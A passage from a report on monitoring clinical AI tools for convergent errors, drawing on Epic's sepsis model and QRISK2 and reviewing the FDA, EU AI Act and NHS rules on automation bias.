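The shortfall came from how Epic defined sepsis when it developed the model. Epic identified cases from billing records and treated the time of a clinician's intervention, such as ordering antibiotics, as the start of the illness. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. "However, we know that clinicians miss sepsis," Singh said. A model developed this way is likely to miss some of the same cases that clinicians miss, so the absence of an alert is weak evidence that a nurse and a doctor were right to see no danger.

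Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic disputed the findings, citing a sample of 11,500 patients in which its system was associated with 4% lower mortality from sepsis. Epic also said that the Michigan team had set a low threshold for alerts, which would produce more false alarms. But a low threshold should also catch more cases, so it cannot explain the missed ones.

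The Michigan results appeared about three years after the model's release. The team could find the problem because its definition of sepsis did not depend on whether a clinician had spotted the condition. If the team had counted only the cases that staff recognised, the model would have looked better than it was.

Performance also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with results from 47%, slightly worse than chance, to 83%. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that a study of nine hospitals found the model did worse where sepsis and cancer were more common. A good result at one hospital is therefore weak evidence of how the model will perform at another.

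Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits and stays at four US health systems. The new version scored 82% to 92% on the same measure and beat the original at every site. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed an alert threshold of 14 out of 100 and another needed 37. At those settings, only 13% to 26% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis.

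In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study reported evidence against the original model, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used it, by Epic's count.

Both of these tools return a number that investigators can recalculate from the same inputs. An LLM's answers to the same input vary, and its supplier can change the base model that a product uses. These changes may make an LLM's mistakes less uniform across patients, but they also make a fault harder to reproduce and trace.

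### A monitoring plan

The following plan has five parts because each misses something that another can catch. No trial has tested the whole plan.

| What the clinic does | What it can detect | What it misses | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has one reader judge a random share of cases unaided | Mistakes that clinicians make because of the tool, and declining unaided skill | Rare faults, and cases that people and the tool both get wrong | Any clinic where two people judge each case |
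| Reruns known test cases after each update | Changes in the tool's answers | Kinds of patient absent from the test set, and how clinicians respond to the answers | A hospital or group of hospitals, with the supplier's help |
| Tracks disagreement and override rates at each site | Sudden changes, and sites where clinicians have stopped overriding the tool | A fault that has been present everywhere from the start | Whoever holds the logs, usually the hospital or supplier |
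| Follows up cases on which everyone agreed | Convergent errors | Errors that never come to light | A hospital audit team or disease registry |
| Records which version informed each patient's care | Who was exposed, once somebody has found a fault | Use of chatbots outside the hospital's systems | The hospital and supplier together |

**Unaided reads.** For some scans, one of the two readers should work without the tool. Software should choose these scans at random, because clinicians may pick the easy ones. The other reader uses the tool as usual, so the patient still benefits from it. In the hypothetical clinic, the two readers would disagree on 290 of every 1,000 such scans, compared with 210 when both use the tool. The clinic should collect the disagreements in which the unaided reader turns out to be right, since these show where the tool is misleading people.

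Unaided reads are a poor way to find rare faults. If a fault affects one patient in 2,000 and a clinic reads 5% of cases without the tool, it will give an unaided read to about one affected patient for every 40,000 patients it sees. A clinic with 5,000 patients a year would have one such case about every eight years, whereas 100 such clinics pooling their results would have about 12 a year.

Test cases have to run through the live system, as the QRISK2 fault shows. A tester who typed a patient's details into the calculator by hand would have got the right score and missed the fault. A dummy patient in the record system, with coded diagnoses, could have exposed it. The expected answers also have to come from somewhere other than the tool, such as a confirmed diagnosis or a separate calculation. Otherwise the test detects only changes and will miss a fault that was there from the beginning.

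When testing an LLM, the hospital should ask each question several times and in different wordings. It should also repeat the test on a schedule, in case the supplier changes the base model without announcing it. If an update breaks 5% of cases, a set of 60 test cases has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. When a new version arrives, the hospital can run the old and new ones side by side and show clinicians only one. The four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study did something similar after they switched models, calculating the original model's scores in the background.

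**Disagreement and override rates** are easy to collect but can change little when a model gets much worse. Suppose an update doubles the model's error rate in the hypothetical clinic from 10% to 20%, and readers keep following the model half the time. The scans that the first two readers both get wrong rise from 45 to 80 per 1,000, while their disagreements rise only from 210 to 240. A manager could easily dismiss the rise in disagreements, or even welcome it as a sign that readers were thinking for themselves.

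A falling override rate is equally ambiguous, as with the radiologists who came to reject fewer of the blood clots their software flagged. The clinic can interpret the rate better by comparing it with the tool's results on the test cases. If clinicians override the tool less often while those results are getting worse, they have probably stopped checking it.

**Cases on which everyone agreed.** This is the only part of the audit that checks directly for convergent errors. In the hypothetical clinic, about one agreed answer in 18 is wrong, so an audit of 200 agreed answers would include about 11 mistakes. Real screening programmes need another method because so few women have cancer. In the Norwegian programme, about one woman in 660 had an interval cancer after both radiologists had scored her scan as negative. It makes more sense to start from the cancer registry and look back at the earlier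 scans than to reread normal scans at random.

Reviewers should not use the tool they are checking. If the clinic has kept clinicians' first answers, reviewers can start with cases in which someone abandoned theirs to reach agreement.

To help trace affected patients, the record of each output should include the patient, the time, the version of the tool and its base model, the inputs, the answer and who saw it. The inputs let a hospital recalculate what the tool should have shown that day, which GPs reviewing QRISK2 scores could not easily do. The record also has to cover copies of AI-written text, because a clinician who relies on a summary copied into a referral letter may not appear in the tool's log.

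A small practice cannot do all of this, but it could start by recording the tool's versions and running a few dummy patients through it, and could send its results to a regional group. Hospitals can pool findings without pooling patient records, as Wong and colleagues did when they analysed each health system's data separately and combined only the results.

Somebody also needs the authority to switch the tool off. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues warn in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (2026) that hospitals may leave decisions about AI to separate departments, so nobody has an overall view of the risks. They recommend central oversight and a planned response to incidents. The plan should include what clinicians will use while the tool is off. When TPP disabled its calculator, GPs could use the online version, but a department whose clinicians no longer practise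 working without their tool may have no fallback.

### What the rules require

The current rules described here mention automation bias and call for various kinds of monitoring, but none requires anyone to measure whether different users make the same errors.

In the United States, software that advises clinicians is not regulated as a medical device if it meets four legal criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information such as symptoms or guidelines, and it must support a clinician's decision. It must also let the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the clinician does not rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it revised on 6 January and reissued on 29 January.

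The main change concerns software that offers a single recommendation. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the 2022 version required more than one option. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This could make convergent errors harder to avoid, because clinicians would lose the kind of ranked list that helped senior doctors reject a wrong answer in Li and colleagues' study.

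The FDA considers automation bias a greater danger in urgent situations, because clinicians have too little time to weigh other information, according to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). Software intended for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore remains a device. That would cover a tool for emergency chest pain, but not necessarily one that suggests treatments for arthritis. Cooley criticises the FDA for supporting its concern with a single 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. The medical trials described earlier would have been stronger evidence.

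"Independently" in the fourth criterion means that a clinician can judge the recommendation for themselves, not that clinicians judge independently of each other. Two clinicians could review the same explanation, find it convincing and make the same mistake. The FDA recommends that developers describe their data, validation studies and any known limitations, but its criteria include no test of how errors coincide among users. General-purpose chatbots have had even less scrutiny. Hashimoto and colleagues note that the FDA has not evaluated or authorised them for clinical decision support.

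*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight, requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on the output, and to override or stop the system. Vicente and Matute's experiments suggest that awareness alone may not achieve much. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For example, the hospital rather than the provider decides how many scans a radiologist must read in a day.

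When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, the same article requires at least two competent people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. The Act has no equivalent rule for diagnosis, and even the biometric rule does not require anyone to measure how often both people confirm a false match.

The European Commission's *Article 26* will require hospitals that use high-risk systems to monitor each system according to the provider's instructions, report serious incidents, and suspend use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Hospitals must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum would have been far too short for QRISK2, whose faults went back seven years.

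These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Manufacturers had lobbied for medical devices to follow their own sector's rules instead, but Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that the final compromise rejected this.

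In England, the NHS standard DCB0160 requires organisations that deploy health software to assess and log its hazards. A hospital could list convergent error among them, but the standard does not specifically require this. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance that recommends continued monitoring of AI tools and confidential reporting of safety events. However, reporting depends on someone noticing that something went wrong.

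In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), five radiology societies jointly repeat a 2019 warning that widespread use of AI can increase the risk of "systemic errors with high consequence". They add that automation bias may be worse when radiologists are tired or short-staffed. They advise departments to test a tool on their own patients before introducing it and then monitor its accuracy. A department that did both would know how often its tool was wrong, but would still need radiologists to read some images without the tool to find out how often they shared its errors.
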